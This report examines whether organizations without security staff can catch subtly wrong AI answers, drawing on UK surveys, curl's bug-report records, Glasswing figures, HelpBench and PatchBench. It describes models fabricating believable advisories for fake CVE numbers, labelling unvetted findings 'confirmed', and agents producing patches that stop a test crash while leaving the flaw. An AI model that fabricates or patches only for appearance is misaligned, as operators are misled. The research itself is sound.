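# Can organizations without security expertise tell when an AI model is subtly wrong about security?

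## What organizations ask of the model, and what a subtle error is

Large organizations employ security specialists to keep intruders out of their computers, networks and data. Most organizations have no such specialists, and people now ask large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the questions they would once have asked a specialist. They ask whether a system has a weakness, how bad it is, and what to do about it. The operator is the person in the organization who reads the answer and decides whether to act on it. In a small firm, that may be the owner. The operator is often the only person in a position to notice a wrong answer.

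### The basic terms

A vulnerability is a defect in software, or in how it is set up, that lets an attacker do something they should not be able to do, such as read a stranger's medical records. When a vulnerability in a published product becomes public, it usually gets a number in an international catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The CVE number consists of a year and a serial number, and it lets people confirm they are discussing the same flaw. Most entries also get a severity score, usually on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The score depends on factors such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over the internet, whether they need a login first, and how much damage they can do. A score of 9 or above counts as critical.

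An exploit is code or a technique that uses a vulnerability to attack a system. A proof of concept is an input or script that shows a vulnerability exists by triggering it, without necessarily harming anything. The root cause is the defect that makes the vulnerability possible, and it can be far from where the program fails. For example, software may crash while printing a bill because a different routine accepted a name that was too long much earlier. A patch is a code change meant to remove a vulnerability.

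A security operations centre, or SOC, is a team of analysts who review alerts from monitoring software, decide which are real intrusions, and respond to those. Large organizations use SOCs to watch for attacks, as do companies that sell this service to others.

### Who has no specialist to ask

For the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), interviewers asked 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities for the person most responsible for cyber security and recorded that person's job title. In businesses with fewer than ten employees, only 3% of these people had an IT role, while 22% were chief executives and 16% were owners. The most common title was general office manager in businesses with 10 to 49 employees, and trustee in charities. Job titles are a rough guide to whether an organization has technical staff, since the boss may take the call even at a firm that employs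 a technician. But according to the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report*, organizations with under 50 employees, which make up the overwhelming majority of businesses and charities, typically employ no security or IT professional.

*Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025*, a UK government survey based on interviews from 2024, reports that 49% of businesses and 59% of charities had a basic skills gap. In these organizations, the people in charge of security were not confident they could do at least one of nine routine tasks, such as setting up a firewall or removing malicious software, and the organization had not hired someone else to do it. Because the survey measures confidence, people who are wrongly sure of their skills count as having no gap.

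Public bodies did much better, at 14%, though the sample was only 111, so a council where nobody can set up a firewall seems to be the exception. The difference was smaller for harder work, such as interpreting malicious code or testing a network by attacking it, where 21% of public bodies had a gap, compared with 30% of businesses. Neither survey specifically samples volunteer software projects, which differ again because a maintainer may be an excellent programmer who has never studied how attackers work.

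The usual remedy is to pay an outside provider, as 48% of businesses and 25% of charities do. But the operator then has to judge the provider. The UK government found that 23% of businesses and 40% of charities that outsource security work lacked confidence in judging whether their provider was good value. Others ask relatives. One owner of a very small business told the UK government's interviewers about asking their grandchildren, but the advice was too in-depth to follow. A chatbot that explains things in plain language, at any hour and for little or no money, probably looks attractive to someone in that position.

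### What people ask

The studies of what people actually ask cover professional analysts, posters on security forums, and members of the public, but not organizations such as clinics or parish councils. What those organizations ask has to be inferred from these related groups.

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examines 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at one security company put to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The largest group, 31%, concerned commands, where an analyst would paste in a line of code from a suspicious machine and ask what it did. Another 22% were requests to write or edit text, and 11% concerned scripts and other code. Only about 4% were requests for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues interpret this as analysts keeping the decision for themselves. That is plausible, but GPT-4's explanations of commands often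 pointed out suspicious behaviour and recommended next steps, so an analyst who had asked only for an explanation could get most of a verdict as well. The study did not grade the answers, and nearly all of these analysts had three to five years of experience to help them judge what GPT-4 told them.

Forum posts show a wider range of uses. Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, analysed 892 posts from cybersecurity forums on Reddit, written between December 2022 and September 2025. Of the 325 posts that described a use, 43% concerned sorting alerts and responding to incidents, 27% writing scripts and search queries, and 26% reports and other documents. One poster asked the model what CVSS score to give a flaw they had found. Five posts described systems that handled whole classes of alert with almost no human involvement. Of 58 opinions on the tools'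 reliability, 55 were negative. Nobody could check the posters' job titles, and people who post about AI on Reddit are probably keener on new technology than their colleagues.

The public's questions are closer to what an untrained operator might type. Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, searched 3.2 million chatbot conversations and found 14,727 prompts about security or privacy. They read 450 of them closely, 50 from each of nine topics, so the sample doesn't show how common each kind of question is overall. A third of the 450 were requests for general knowledge. Seven were requests to assess an app, website or system, such as "Is Temu the shopping app safe?"

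They also tested the quality of current answers by putting 270 requests for advice to five models, ten times each, and having three models score the results against checklists that two researchers had reviewed. GPT 5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, averaged at least 7 out of 10 ("good but improvable") on 98% of the prompts. Llama 4, whose weights anyone can download, did so on 47%. An answer can satisfy a checklist and still contain an error, so the first figure doesn't imply an error rate of 2%. For example, when asked whether HTTPS, the padlock in the browser, makes a site safe, Claude 4.7 said in one answer that HTTPS guarantees both encryption and the identity of the domain, and in another that it guarantees only encryption. The second answer is wrong, but both scored 9 or more.

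### Four kinds of answer

Most answers that lead to a security decision are findings, severity judgements, all-clears or remediation advice. Each can be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. A hypothetical example is a dental clinic where the office manager looks after the computers along with everything else.

The manager asks whether the booking website has any known holes. The reply is a finding, a claim that a particular piece of software or configuration has a vulnerability, and it includes a CVE number for the clinic's web server. The manager looks up the number and sees that it is real and that the catalogue lists the version on the clinic's machine. But the finding is false, because the operating system's supplier fixed that version months ago without changing its version number, as Linux suppliers commonly do. The manager doesn't know this, so the clinic pays for an emergency upgrade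 it doesn't need.

Now suppose the booking software really does have a flaw, and the manager asks how urgent it is. The model rates it "medium" because an attacker would have to log in first. The public score is also medium, so the repair waits until next quarter. But anyone can open a patient account at this clinic in a minute, so the login requirement doesn't keep attackers out.

To get an all-clear, the manager pastes the firewall rules into the model and asks whether outsiders can reach the server that holds patient records. The answer is no, which is a correct reading of the rules. But the rules cover only IPv4, the older of the internet's two addressing systems, and the server also has an unprotected address in the newer one, IPv6. The manager tries the IPv4 address from home and gets no reply, which seems to confirm the answer.

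Finally, somebody breaks into the receptionist's email account, and the manager asks what to do. The remediation advice is to change the password and require a code from a phone at each login. Both are good steps, but neither stops the mailbox from forwarding a copy of every message to an outside address, which the intruder has set it to do. The manager tests the new login, finds that it works, and closes the matter.

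Each of these answers would be reasonable elsewhere but is wrong for this clinic because of a detail that nobody had typed in. None of them contains an invented fact. A model with direct access to the clinic's systems could have looked for some of those details if it had identified them as relevant.

### When an error is subtle

An answer is subtly wrong when its error passes every check the operator would ordinarily make, so whether an error is subtle depends on the operator. The clinic would miss the error in the all-clear, but a hospital with its own network team would routinely scan both kinds of address and find the open server the same day.

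A crude error can also be subtle to an operator who doesn't check for it. Anyone can look up a CVE number for free, so a made-up one is about as crude as an error gets, but an operator who never looks them up will still accept it.

So nobody can tell how subtle an error is from the answer alone. Tests of a model can measure how often it is wrong, but how often its errors go unnoticed depends on what a particular organization does with the answers. An organization can notice more errors without learning much about security. For example, an operator who asks about HTTPS once sees no sign of trouble, but asking several times may produce answers that disagree. The operator won't know which to believe but will know to look further.

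### Claims of presence and claims of absence

Some answers are much easier to check than others. "This is vulnerable" means there is at least one way in, so one working example proves it. If a script run against the clinic's own booking site brings up another patient's appointment, even a manager with no training can see that the site is vulnerable. The script must actually retrieve the appointment, since one that merely prints the word "vulnerable" proves nothing.

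Calling something safe means claiming that no attack on it will work, and no single example can establish that. A form field that holds 20 bytes of text can take 256^20 different entries, or roughly 10^48, so a million harmless attempts leave practically all of them untried, and an attacker needs only one that works. A failed attack is weak evidence even against the claim that a vulnerability exists, since the script may have failed because of a typing error.

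Some other claims of absence are easy to miss. "This is fixed" is one. If the old proof of concept fails after a patch, that shows only that one input no longer works, and a patch can block that input while leaving the root cause in place. A low severity judgement usually includes a claim of absence too. Someone who calls a flaw minor because an attacker "can only" see the clinic's opening hours is claiming that no attacker will find a way to do more with it.

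Some absences can still be proved. A complete inventory can show that the clinic does not run the affected product, and mathematicians can prove that certain programs never do certain things. But such a proof has to cover every case, and an operator who cannot follow it, or cannot tell whether the inventory is complete, has to trust someone else's word.

No example can back up a plain "yes" to the natural question "Is it safe?", but an answer can reasonably describe what the model examined and what it left out. The checklists of Kim and colleagues partly require this. One prompt asked whether software libraries for QUIC, a protocol that carries web traffic, have vulnerabilities, and its checklist counts it as a fault to claim "no vulnerabilities" without evidence. That is a sensible standard, though an operator has to know to apply it.

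### How many errors survive

A wrong answer does harm only if somebody accepts it and acts on it. Call such an answer a surviving error. How common surviving errors are depends on three rates:

- the error rate *e*, the share of the model's answers that are wrong;
- the catch rate *c*, the share of wrong answers that the reader, or some check, rejects;
- the wrongful rejection rate *w*, the share of right answers that the reader or check rejects.

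Of all the answers, a fraction e(1−c) are wrong and get accepted, and a fraction (1−e)(1−w) are right and get accepted. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is therefore

e(1−c) / [e(1−c) + (1−e)(1−w)]

Here are two invented cases, for 1,000 answers each.

| | Weaker model, sharper reader | Better model, duller reader |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate *e* | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Catch rate *c* | 0.5 | 0.1 |
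| Wrongful rejection rate *w* | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 50 | 18 |
| Right answers accepted | 810 | 882 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | about 5.8% | 2% |

The reader in the second column catches a fifth as large a share of the errors but still misses fewer errors in total. So a falling catch rate does not by itself show that an organization is worse off. The catch rate will quite likely fall as models improve, partly because the remaining errors may be harder to see, and partly because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to treat the lack of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong, despite other available evidence.

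The reader in the second column rejects wrong answers and right answers at the same rate, 10%, which amounts to rejecting at random. Of the 100 answers this reader rejects, 98 are right. Among the accepted answers, 2% are wrong, the same share as if the reader had accepted everything. In general, reading the answers lowers that share only when c is greater than w, so a study that reports how many errors people caught but not how many right answers they rejected cannot show whether their judgement helped.

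The formula gives surviving errors as a share, but the harm to an organization depends on their number. If people ask the better model three times as many questions because it is better, the 18 surviving errors become 54, more than the weaker model left. The formula also gives every error the same weight, although exposing patient records is much worse than making a needless upgrade, so it makes sense to estimate the rates separately for each kind of answer. An operator may well catch a fair number of false findings, because somebody can ask for a proof of concept and watch it fail, but there is nothing similar to run when the model wrongly says that a system is safe.

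## How models go wrong in finding and judging vulnerabilities

A proof of concept will expose an invented flaw, but invented flaws are no longer the main problem. The history of curl, a free program that other software uses to transfer data over the internet, shows this change. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, writes in *The pressure* that curl has perhaps thirty billion installations. Its maintainers assess every security report they receive and try to publish the outcome, which gives an unusually good count of how often findings are wrong. The count doesn't show how often ordinary operators would catch the wrong ones, because hardly anyone is better qualified than the maintainers to judge a claim about curl.

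### Invented flaws

From April 2019, curl paid bounties to people who reported real vulnerabilities. The program led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid over $100,000. For years, somewhat more than 15% of reports were real, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. Stenberg blamed much of the decline on reports that AI had made up and on reporters whom AI had misled. Some false reports took a long time to debunk, and the project stopped paying bounties on January 31, 2026.

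In a 2024 experiment reported in *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations*, Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT 100 real CVE numbers and 100 that a script had made up. They asked it to write an advisory for each one, a short notice that names the affected product, the defect and its severity. A single evaluator found 96% of the advisories for real numbers believable, and 97% of those for fake ones. But 95% of the advisories for real numbers described something entirely unrelated to the actual flaw. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether the fake numbers were real, it didn't flag any as fake.

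That result is old, and the study doesn't give the version of ChatGPT. The prompt also told the model to fill in a set of labels and write nothing else, which left little room to flag an unrecognized number. A model that can search the catalogue has less need to guess. The experiment still shows that a believable advisory was no evidence that the flaw existed.

Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop* that made-up reports to curl have practically stopped since spring 2026, even though every report of the preceding few months had involved AI to some extent. In April he already put the share of confirmed vulnerabilities at 15–16%, about the same as in 2024, while reports were arriving at roughly twice the 2025 rate. The end of the bug bounty may explain part of the improvement, since it removed a reason to send junk, but it can't explain why the volume doubled. Maintainers of more than two dozen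 other projects told him in an informal poll that they saw the same trend, and better models seem the most likely cause.

### Real bugs that are not vulnerabilities

Even at a confirmed rate of 15–16%, about five reports in six are not vulnerabilities, or at least not new ones. Many of these describe real bugs. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of the vulnerability reports to curl concerned what the maintainers call "just a bug". Stenberg writes that AI models are still bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability, and that human reporters are too.

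It is hard to tell a vulnerability from an ordinary bug because the difference often isn't in the code. Suppose a program crashes when given a 5,000-character file name. The crash is a nuisance if only the person running the program can choose the name, but it is a vulnerability if the name comes from a website, because a stranger can then cause the crash. To judge which it is, a reviewer has to know who controls the input, what the documentation warns against, and how people use the software. Many recent reports to curl depend on combinations of options that a model put together and nobody is likely to use.

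The best-known test of this came in May 2026. The month before, Anthropic had announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and given access only to selected organizations because the model was so good at finding security flaws. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) recounts how somebody with access ran the model on curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent the maintainers the report. The report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After some hours of work, the curl security team upheld one of them, at low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were shortcomings that curl's documentation already described.

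"Confirmed" here meant that the model had rechecked each finding against the source code, but an operator would probably assume that somebody else had checked. The report was much more accurate on about twenty other problems that it listed as ordinary bugs, with barely any false positives. So the model seems to have read the code well but misjudged the significance of what it found.

Five findings are too few to estimate a rate, but a larger batch followed. In November 2026, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service that checks open-source projects, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five (11%), classed 36 as bugs but not vulnerabilities, and classed three as not bugs at all. The change recommended in the remaining report would have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to fix.

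The 45 findings came with reproducers, which are scripts that make the problem happen. A reproducer can work and still show only that curl does something odd, and judging whether the odd behavior is dangerous takes expertise. The operator therefore has to ask for a demonstration of harm, such as a stranger's appointment appearing on the screen.

Anthropic's own figures look very different. In Project Glasswing, the company and its partners use Mythos Preview and other Claude models to search important software for flaws. According to Anthropic's dashboard (2026), six outside security firms engaged by the company had reviewed 6,376 findings in open-source software by November 2, 2026, and judged 94.2% of them valid. The firms reproduced each problem and decided whether it was real. The valid findings include flaws that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely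 to fix because, for example, they fall outside what the software is meant to defend against.

Most of the gap between 94% and 11% seems to come from that definition. If curl's maintainers had counted every real problem, the OSS Scanner would have scored 41 out of 45, or 91%.

| | Who judged | Findings | Real problem of some kind | Upheld as a vulnerability by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos on curl, May 2026 | curl maintainers | 5 | 2 (40%) | 1 (20%) |
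| OSS Scanner on curl, November 2026 | curl maintainers | 45 | 41 (91%) | 5 (11%) |
| Glasswing, to November 2026 | six security firms | 6,376 | 6,009 (94%) | no figure |

curl probably makes the models look worse than most software would. Experts have combed through it for decades, so few serious flaws are left to find, and in 2026 the project raised its bar for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. Elsewhere Mythos has done better. Anthropic reports that the internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its own systems with it, and that Cloudflare's team considers the rate of false positives better than that of human testers.

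Outsiders have had trouble checking the Glasswing numbers. In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called it a big problem that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic does publish details of a finding once its disclosure window has closed, and it lists the rest in a ledger. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), an analysis for the security company VulnCheck, Patrick Garrity doubted the claimed accuracy because the ledger then held more withdrawn findings (245) than fixed ones (202). Those counts may not justify his doubt, since Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that an entry can also be withdrawn because it duplicates a known issue or because somebody edited it.

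Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one. By November, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 findings they had received. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of these without the outside check, so the maintainers were the first to review them independently.

### Wrong severity

Models also tend to overestimate the severity of real flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, covers 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. The six firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's staff, judged 1,587 of them valid but only 1,094 high or critical. So about 31% of the valid findings were less serious than the model had estimated.

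Maintainers disagree with the model more often. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of the findings in the ledger that both it and a maintainer had scored as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. These were a small subset of all the findings, and the ledger doesn't give the reasoning behind the scores, so the cause of the gap is unclear. Anthropic's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* policy is generally to defer to the maintainer in such disputes. That seems right, since maintainers know how people use their software, but they aren't neutral, because every vulnerability they accept means more work. curl raised its bar while its team was nearly overwhelmed.

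Both comparisons also consist mostly of findings that the model had rated near the top of the scale, so reviewers could agree with the rating or lower it but could hardly raise it. The comparisons would rarely include a serious flaw that the model had rated low, because the reviewers took the high and critical findings first. Stenberg says it is basically unheard of for a researcher to understate a problem, but someone who thinks a problem is trivial may never report it.

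For an operator, underrating a flaw is much worse than overrating it. An overrated flaw leads to a hurried repair, but an underrated one, like the dental clinic's "medium" flaw that any patient with an account could exploit, stays open for months. The published figures provide almost no information about how often that happens.

### Missed flaws

Nobody knows how many flaws real software contains, so researchers can't calculate how many a model misses. They can get around this by planting flaws, as the organizers of AIxCC, a contest for automated security tools that ended in 2025, did in curl. But Stenberg thought the planted flaws were rather straightforward and suspected that many current tools would find them, so a good score on such a test may not predict how well a model finds flaws that arose by accident.

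The other approach is to wait and see what vulnerabilities are found later. Before Mythos scanned curl, several other AI tools had done so and prompted between 200 and 300 bug fixes. Mythos then found one vulnerability. Stenberg reports that midway through the same release cycle, the maintainers had confirmed twelve, a project record. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) reports another 22 in October, including the first of high severity in three years. Some of the faulty code may be newer than the Mythos scan, since the project merges about ten changes a day, but it is hard to believe that all of it is.

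The Mythos report had said that problems in the most heavily used parts of curl were unlikely because so many people and tools had examined them. Stenberg wrote that the model "correctly found no problems" there, but nobody could have known in May that this was correct. A small firm that received the same report about its own software would have even less reason to question that passage. Even a careful search by a very capable model supports the claim that the search found one flaw much better than the claim that only one flaw exists.

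### Advice that does not fit

Most operators want to know what to do, rather than to search source code, and the largest test of such advice is of advice to consumers. *HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) turned 450 Reddit posts about privacy, safety and security into questions for a chatbot. For each question, experts wrote a scoring rubric that awarded points for stating important facts and avoiding known misconceptions, and some more for tone and brevity. The researchers asked 18 models every question five times, including GPT 5.0, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4 and DeepSeek 3.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the 40,500 answers, after the team had tuned its instructions until its scores correlated well with the experts' (0.85, where 1 is perfect).

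The average score was 82%. About 14% of the answers scored below 65%, which the paper rounds to one in ten but is closer to one in seven. The share of answers below 65% ranged from 7% for GPT 5.0 to 36% for Qwen 3. For 7% of the questions, all 18 models averaged below 65%, so an operator who asked a second chatbot one of those questions would probably have got another poor answer.

These scores are not error rates, because a correct answer can lose points for rambling and a wrong one can gain points for clarity. One of the paper's worked examples shows the second problem. A user destroys sensitive files by moving them into an encrypted vault, locking it, discarding the password and shredding the vault, and asks whether all this is necessary. The method is flawed because moving a file into the vault makes an encrypted copy and deletes the original in the ordinary way, so recovery software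 may be able to restore it.

The sample answer missed this and called the method "thorough". It scored 24 of the rubric's 43 points (56%), earning all 13 points for delivery but only 11 of the 30 for facts. The user would see that the file was gone from its folder and that the vault was gone too, and would have no reason to look further. Answers to this question averaged 53% across all the models.

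Some of the worst answers would have been sound advice for a different person. When asked how to remove spyware, most models gave technical instructions without warning that an abusive partner who had installed it might notice the removal and turn violent. In another case, a model told somebody with a suspected infection to get rid of the device. Yet the models' scores differed by at most three percentage points between questions that mentioned precautions the user had already taken and questions that didn't. The models seem able to use context when the user supplies it, but a user without expertise often doesn't know which details matter.

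This happens without AI as well. The IT staff of a large American power company asked Stenberg to upgrade a curl file on their Windows machines because a conventional vulnerability scanner had flagged it as out of date. Installing the latest version is normally excellent advice, but another application had installed this file in a form built for that application, and a replacement from anyone else would most likely have crashed it. The right step was to find out which application used the file and ask its supplier. A chatbot that knew only the file's name and version could easily have recommended the upgrade too.

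A wrong idea about security can also produce the same mistake in many answers. *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o-Mini and GPT-5-Mini, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 and Meta's Llama-3.1 on tasks that ranged from multiple-choice questions to university course projects. The models did well at recalling facts and recognizing known vulnerabilities, but much worse at evaluating a design or creating a secure system. The researchers identified 51 recurring patterns of misconception. Asking again is a poor defence against such mistakes because the second answer may well repeat them. Most of the models tested were small or inexpensive even in 2025, so these patterns may not describe the best current models.

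It is less clear whether models' advice is improving than whether their findings are. In HelpBench, newer versions of the same model mostly scored within three points of their predecessors, and some scored lower. Qwen was the exception, gaining 16 points. Kim and colleagues got better results with the later GPT 5.5, but they used different questions and checklists, so the two tests can't be compared to show a trend. The curl and Glasswing records are better evidence about models from late 2026, but they cover findings in code rather than advice.

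### Whether the remaining errors are harder to notice

As models improve, their crude errors may decline faster than their subtle ones. In a hypothetical case, a reader catches 90% of crude errors and 10% of subtle ones. An old model makes 80 crude errors and 20 subtle ones, so the reader catches 74 of the 100 and misses 26. A new model makes 10 crude errors and the same 20 subtle ones, so the reader catches 11 of the 30 and misses 19. The reader's catch rate falls from 74% to 37%, even though their ability to spot each kind of error hasn't changed.

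The number of subtle errors could also grow as models get stronger. A stronger model can work out that six unusual options in a particular order make curl misbehave, and then be wrong about whether that matters. A weak model can't make this mistake because it can't find the misbehavior.

curl's history fits this account fairly well. In 2025 many of the bad reports described things that didn't exist, and a programmer could in principle refute them by looking at the code. The bad reports of late 2026 mostly describe things that do exist, and refuting them takes a judgement about attackers and users. The share of "just a bug" reports was 80% in the OSS Scanner's batch, against 43% earlier in the year, though the higher bar accounts for some of that, and a single scanner's output isn't comparable with everybody's reports.

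Some evidence points the other way. Crude errors weren't always easy to catch, since made-up reports were often slow to debunk. Good reproducers used to be among the hardest parts of a report to write, but Stenberg says they now take "just a prompt or two". That makes at least the factual part of a claim easier to check. Many of the remaining errors also do little harm. A maintainer who treats an ordinary bug as a vulnerability wastes some effort but ends up with better software.

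None of this measures whether readers notice fewer errors. Measuring that would take an experiment in which the same people judge answers from older and newer models, and neither the curl records nor the benchmarks include one. Averages could also hide the most important errors. An operator who followed all 45 of the OSS Scanner's reports would have fixed 41 real problems, most of them trivial, and introduced one new security hole.

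## How a patch can pass its test and still be wrong

curl's maintainers could tell that one of the OSS Scanner's recommended changes would create a vulnerability. Someone who can't judge code would probably test a patch the way people test most repairs, by checking whether the problem has gone away. If a script used to crash the program and no longer does, the patch seems to work.

In 2026 several research groups compared this check with stricter ones. Between a fifth and more than half of the patches that passed this check were wrong, depending on the tasks and the model. The patches came from agents, which are models that can open files, edit code and run programs without a person approving each step. The results matter most to organizations that maintain their own code, such as volunteer projects and small firms with custom software. A dental clinic normally gets its patches from suppliers,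 but those suppliers may use agents too.

### A mistake in one place and a crash in another

*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces how an agent handled a flaw in mruby, a compact version of the programming language Ruby. The flaw, CVE-2022-1276, makes mruby read memory it shouldn't, which can crash a program or leak its data.

mruby runs a program in two stages. A compiler translates the program into simple instructions, and a virtual machine then carries them out. Both have to follow the same rule for passing arguments, which are the values that a function works on. If there are 14 arguments or fewer, the compiler passes them individually. If there are 15 or more, it packs them into a list and passes the list. The virtual machine counts the arguments to determine which method the compiler used.

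One kind of assignment passes two extra values with the ordinary arguments. The compiler therefore has to start packing values into a list at 13 ordinary arguments, which make 15 values in total, but its code started at 14. With exactly 13, it passed 15 separate values. Because the count was 15, the virtual machine treated the first value as the address of a list and read whatever was in memory there.

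Suppose a warehouse ships up to 14 items loose and puts larger orders in a box. A packer miscounts and ships 15 items loose. The customer's clerk sees "15" on the delivery note, assumes the order is in a box, and cuts open the first item, which is a lamp.

mruby's developers corrected the number in the compiler, which amounts to teaching the packer to count. The agent worked from a crash report, which pointed to the virtual machine because that was where the program failed. So the agent added a check there that the first value really was a list. The clerk now looks for a box before cutting. The crash stopped, but the compiler still packed the arguments wrongly.

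The patch left two problems. First, the agent had guarded only one of the several virtual machine routines that read arguments, so a similar assignment that used a different routine still read the wrong memory. Second, if the first argument is itself a list, the check passes and the virtual machine treats that list's contents as the complete set of arguments. In the warehouse example, the first item is a box of screws, and the clerk records the screws as the whole order. The program doesn't crash, but it calculates with the wrong values.

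Anyone who reran the proof of concept would have seen it fail and had no reason to keep looking, so for most operators this patch is subtly wrong.

### How often the obvious check fails

Shen and colleagues found signs that agents often do this. On SEC-bench, an older set of 300 published vulnerabilities, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the original crash 97.3% of the time. The developers had repaired 92 of the vulnerabilities in code that the crash report doesn't list, but 64% of the agent's patches for those 92 changed code that the report does list. Such a patch may still be correct, since a flaw can have more than one good repair, but rerunning one script can't show whether it is.

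In September 2026, the researchers released PatchBench, a stricter test with 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. They included only flaws whose proper repair lies outside the code listed in the crash report. That probably makes the tasks harder than average, so the failure rates don't describe patching in general. On SEC-bench, about a quarter of the agents' patches had closely matched ones developers had published years before. To try to stop models from reproducing old patches from memory, the researchers moved each PatchBench flaw into a newer version of its software and rewrote the code around it.

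A patch has to pass two kinds of test to count as a solution. The security test uses fuzzing, which runs a program on many automatically altered inputs to find ones that cause trouble. Twenty minutes of fuzzing per task typically produced a few dozen other inputs that triggered the same flaw, and the patch had to block all of them. The semantic test uses harmless inputs. The patched program has to handle them without new memory errors, produce the same output as a version the researchers repaired by hand, and pass the project's own tests.

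Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol did best of the 11 agents. It stopped the original crash in 97.2% of the tasks but solved only 59.2%. The averages for all 11 agents were 83.1% and 45.3%. In 67 tasks, no agent produced a correct patch. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased the share Codex solved only to 61.5%.

Codex failed to solve 87 tasks, and the original crash persisted in only 6 of them, so the obvious check, rerunning the proof of concept, would have caught 7% of the failures. An operator who accepted every patch that stopped the crash would have accepted 207 patches, of which 81 (39%) were wrong.

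The check worked better on some of the other agents. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Shen and colleagues report. OpenHands is an open-source agent that can run different companies' models.

| Agent and model | Stopped the original crash | Solved | Wrong, but stopped the crash | Share of failures the check caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 207 | 126 | 81 | 7% |
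| OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.8 | 198 | 102 | 96 | 14% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 166 | 94 | 72 | 39% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 205 | 90 | 115 | 7% |
| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 183 | 81 | 102 | 23% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 123 | 67 | 56 | 62% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about half as many tasks as Codex but produced fewer wrong patches that seemed to work (56 against 81), because most of its failures were obvious. This is some evidence that, for this one check, better models' errors are harder to notice. But overall ability doesn't fully explain the pattern. GPT-5 solved slightly fewer tasks than Gemini 3.5 Flash but produced 115 wrong patches that seemed to work, the most of any agent. It was very good at stopping crashes and much worse at repairing their causes.

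PatchBench's own tests pass some incomplete fixes. The researchers read the Codex patches that had passed every test and found that 7.1% still left part of the root cause in place. To check whether the tests also rejected good patches, they read all 18 Codex patches that had failed only because their output differed from the reference version's. None was a good patch, so the comparison doesn't seem to have been too strict.

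An operator can't copy this procedure in full, because the output comparison needs a version of the software that somebody has already repaired correctly. The operator can compare the patched program with the vulnerable one instead, but a correct patch sometimes has to change the output, as it did in mruby.

### What wrong patches do to a program

Of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the crash but failed PatchBench's tests, 41 had the same weakness as the mruby patch. They added a check near the crash, but other inputs could still reach the flaw by a different route. Some other patches removed far too much code. One agent stopped an overflow in nDPI, a library that identifies network traffic, by deleting the entire block of code that extracts details about encrypted connections, so nDPI lost that feature.

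An operator is more likely to notice a deleted feature than a flaw that is still reachable by another route. Someone will eventually try to use the feature, but the flaw may cause no visible problems until an attacker finds it.

A patch can also reject legitimate input. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an example from a Northwestern University study. A patch for the programming language PHP could stop a crash by returning an error whenever the input looked unusual, but this also broke calls that PHP is supposed to handle. Both this patch and the correct one passed PHP's existing tests. Only the test the maintainers wrote for their own fix distinguished between them.

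The Northwestern researchers collected the maintainers' tests for 112 real bugs in 84 projects. The newest model they tried, Claude Opus 4.7, stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed those tests only about 61% of the time. Some correct fixes may have been counted as failures. In one case, an agent's fix was correct, but the scoring system recorded a failure because a test the agent had written clashed with the maintainers' file. Telling the agent how to build and test the software improved its results on the C and C++ bugs by 20 percentage points, but an operator who isn't a programmer may not know what to tell it.

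The researchers call a patch that stops the crash but leaves the flaw "strictly worse than no fix at all", because people will think the problem is solved. That seems right if attackers already know another way in. It is less clear if the patch blocks the only known attack, since attackers then have to find another. But a patch to open-source software is public, so attackers can also use it to see where to look.

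Any automated test can miss a wrong patch that a person would catch, so the most convincing figures may come from *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), by Team Atlanta, a Georgia Tech group that built one of the leading tools in the AIxCC contest. The team ran ten combinations of agent and model on 63 crashes from the final, then read all 630 patches by hand. More than one person checked 456 of them. The flaws were artificial, but the contest's organizers had chosen them to cover a range of software, with no special effort to make them hard to patch.

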